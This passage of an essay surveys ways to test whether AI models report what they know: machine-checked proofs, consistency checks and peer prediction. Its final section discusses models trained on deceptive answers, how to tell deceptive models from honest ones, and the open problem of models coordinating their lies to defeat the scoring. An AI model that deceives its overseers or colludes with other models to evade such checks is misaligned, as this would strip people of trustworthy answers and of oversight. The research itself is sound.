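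A truthfulness test needs a model that knows something its supervisors don't, and there is little sign that these models do. When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. That answer was wrong, but nothing suggests that the model had worked out the truth and withheld it. These projects have so far measured what the models know and what has leaked into them. Testing whether they report what they know will probably require better models. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

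### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, researchers can score some answers that are new to everyone without waiting decades. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its current form, concerns functions that turn several numbers into several others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

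In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with the Claude model Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints the function, which turns $(x, y, z)$ into three new numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the function's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both give $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the function isn't reversible. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that the two outputs match, although no mathematician had found such a function in more than 80 years.

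Most proofs are much harder to check by hand. An internal OpenAI model proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the proof checker Lean certified the result. Checking a proof with Lean doesn't require an opinion about whether the result is plausible or an expert who already knew it.

These results also help with mistakes that experts share. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. OpenAI reports that mathematicians had long believed arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until one of its models found better ones. Before then, a human simulator would have given the grid as its answer, and most specialists would have marked it correct. Outside mathematicians checked the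 model's proof, so confirming the result still required experts, but they only had to follow the argument, which is easier than finding it.

A valid proof leaves little doubt about a mathematical statement, so a more useful test of a model's truthfulness is what it claims before it has a proof. Researchers could ask a model how likely each of a thousand unproved statements is to be true, then score its answers as the statements are proved or disproved. If it gave 100 statements a 90% chance each and only 70 turned out to be true, it would be overconfident. The statements that most mathematicians were wrong about would be especially informative, because a model could not get those right by repeating expert opinion.

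The scores would cover only statements that somebody manages to settle, and a model may be least reliable on the others. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* gives an example of a question where one answer would be easier to confirm than the other. The conjecture was that on a flat-sided shape with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other along at most $n - d$ edges. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between opposite corners. Mathematicians have found counterexamples in as few as 19 dimensions, but Epoch AI lists the four-dimensional case as unsolved. A program could confirm a four-dimensional counterexample by counting its sides and the edges needed to get between its corners. If a model says that no counterexample exists, its failure to find one doesn't show that it is right.

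People also have to translate the question into Lean's language, and Lean can't check whether the translation is correct. A proof about equations also doesn't settle every question about the world. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes result shows a flaw in the equations as a description of water. Most questions in medicine, history and politics can't be written in Lean.

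### Catching contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a test that works on some of those questions too. Even if nobody knows the true answers, people may know how they must relate to one another. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to question $x$, the rule is

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

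where $P$ is a relation between the questions and $Q$ is the relation that their answers must then have. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet when they did this to 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once Black had played that move.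 Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced failures by a factor of only three to about seven. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random questions can be misleading.

For forecasts, one of their checks used Bayes' rule, which says that

$$\Pr(A \mid B)\,\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\,\Pr(A)$$

because both sides are the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen. Suppose a model gives $A$ a 40% chance and $B$ a 20% chance. It also says that $A$ has a 90% chance if $B$ happens, and that $B$ has a 10% chance if $A$ happens. Each figure may look reasonable, but the left side is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The four figures can't all be right.

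GPT-4 failed the Bayes' rule check badly on 59% of the sets of questions. On pairs asking whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't, it failed badly on 11%. Telling it to consider both questions together cut that to 3%, but its failure rate rose from 13% to 17% on reworded questions and from 59% to 69% on Bayes' rule. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these changes may be partly due to chance, but they don't suggest that fixing one kind of contradiction fixes the others.

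The legal experiment involved decisions that people disagree about. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. We can see that something is wrong without agreeing on who deserves bail. Consistency checks can therefore be used on some of the moral questions where sandwiching can't, because sandwiching needs experts who agree.

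The scoring rule for forecasts shows why a contradiction proves an error, but consistent answers can still be false. In the table, three models each forecast whether an event will happen and, separately, whether it won't. The last two columns add up the squared errors for both forecasts.

| Chance that it happens | Chance that it doesn't | Total error if it happens | Total error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
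| 70% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Forecasts of 70% that an event will happen and 50% that it won't add up to more than 100%, and changing them to 60% and 40% reduces the error whether or not the event happens. So we can tell that the original forecasts are faulty without knowing anything about the event, though we can't tell which is further off. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are consistent, but if the event happens, their error is by far the largest of the three pairs.

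Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might also catch lies, since they assumed it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a lie the model makes up on the spot, but less so for a popular misconception. People have already worked out answers to most follow-up questions about the misconception, and a human simulator could repeat them.

### Scoring answers by other answers

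Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from crowds, compares answers from different sources. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies it to language models. A small model guesses how another model will answer a question, first without help and then after reading the answer $A_s$ from the model being scored. If the other model's answer is $A_t$, the score is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

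The score is about 1.1 if reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 10% to 30%, and about −0.7 if it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong is less able to predict the right answer.

The paper proves that if all the models start with the same background beliefs, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough. The proof doesn't show that the models' honest answers are true.

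To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters, yet they worked better than direct judgments from a model with 7 billion. When the researchers used the two methods to tell honest models from deceptive ones, direct judging did worse than random guessing if the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger.

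Models that coordinate their lies could defeat the method, and the paper leaves that problem open. Shared mistakes may be a more common problem. If four out of five models answer that stress causes ulcers, one model's answer of "stress" helps predict the other three, while the bare answer "bacteria" probably doesn't. A model could still score well by explaining that bacteria are the cause but most people blame stress, if the small model can use the explanation. More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so adding better models to the group may not help.

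The experiments used exam and textbook questions, whose answers are widely available and agreed on by many models. Unproved mathematical statements would be a harder test. Researchers could rank the models' answers by peer prediction, publish the ranking, and compare it with any proofs or counterexamples found later.
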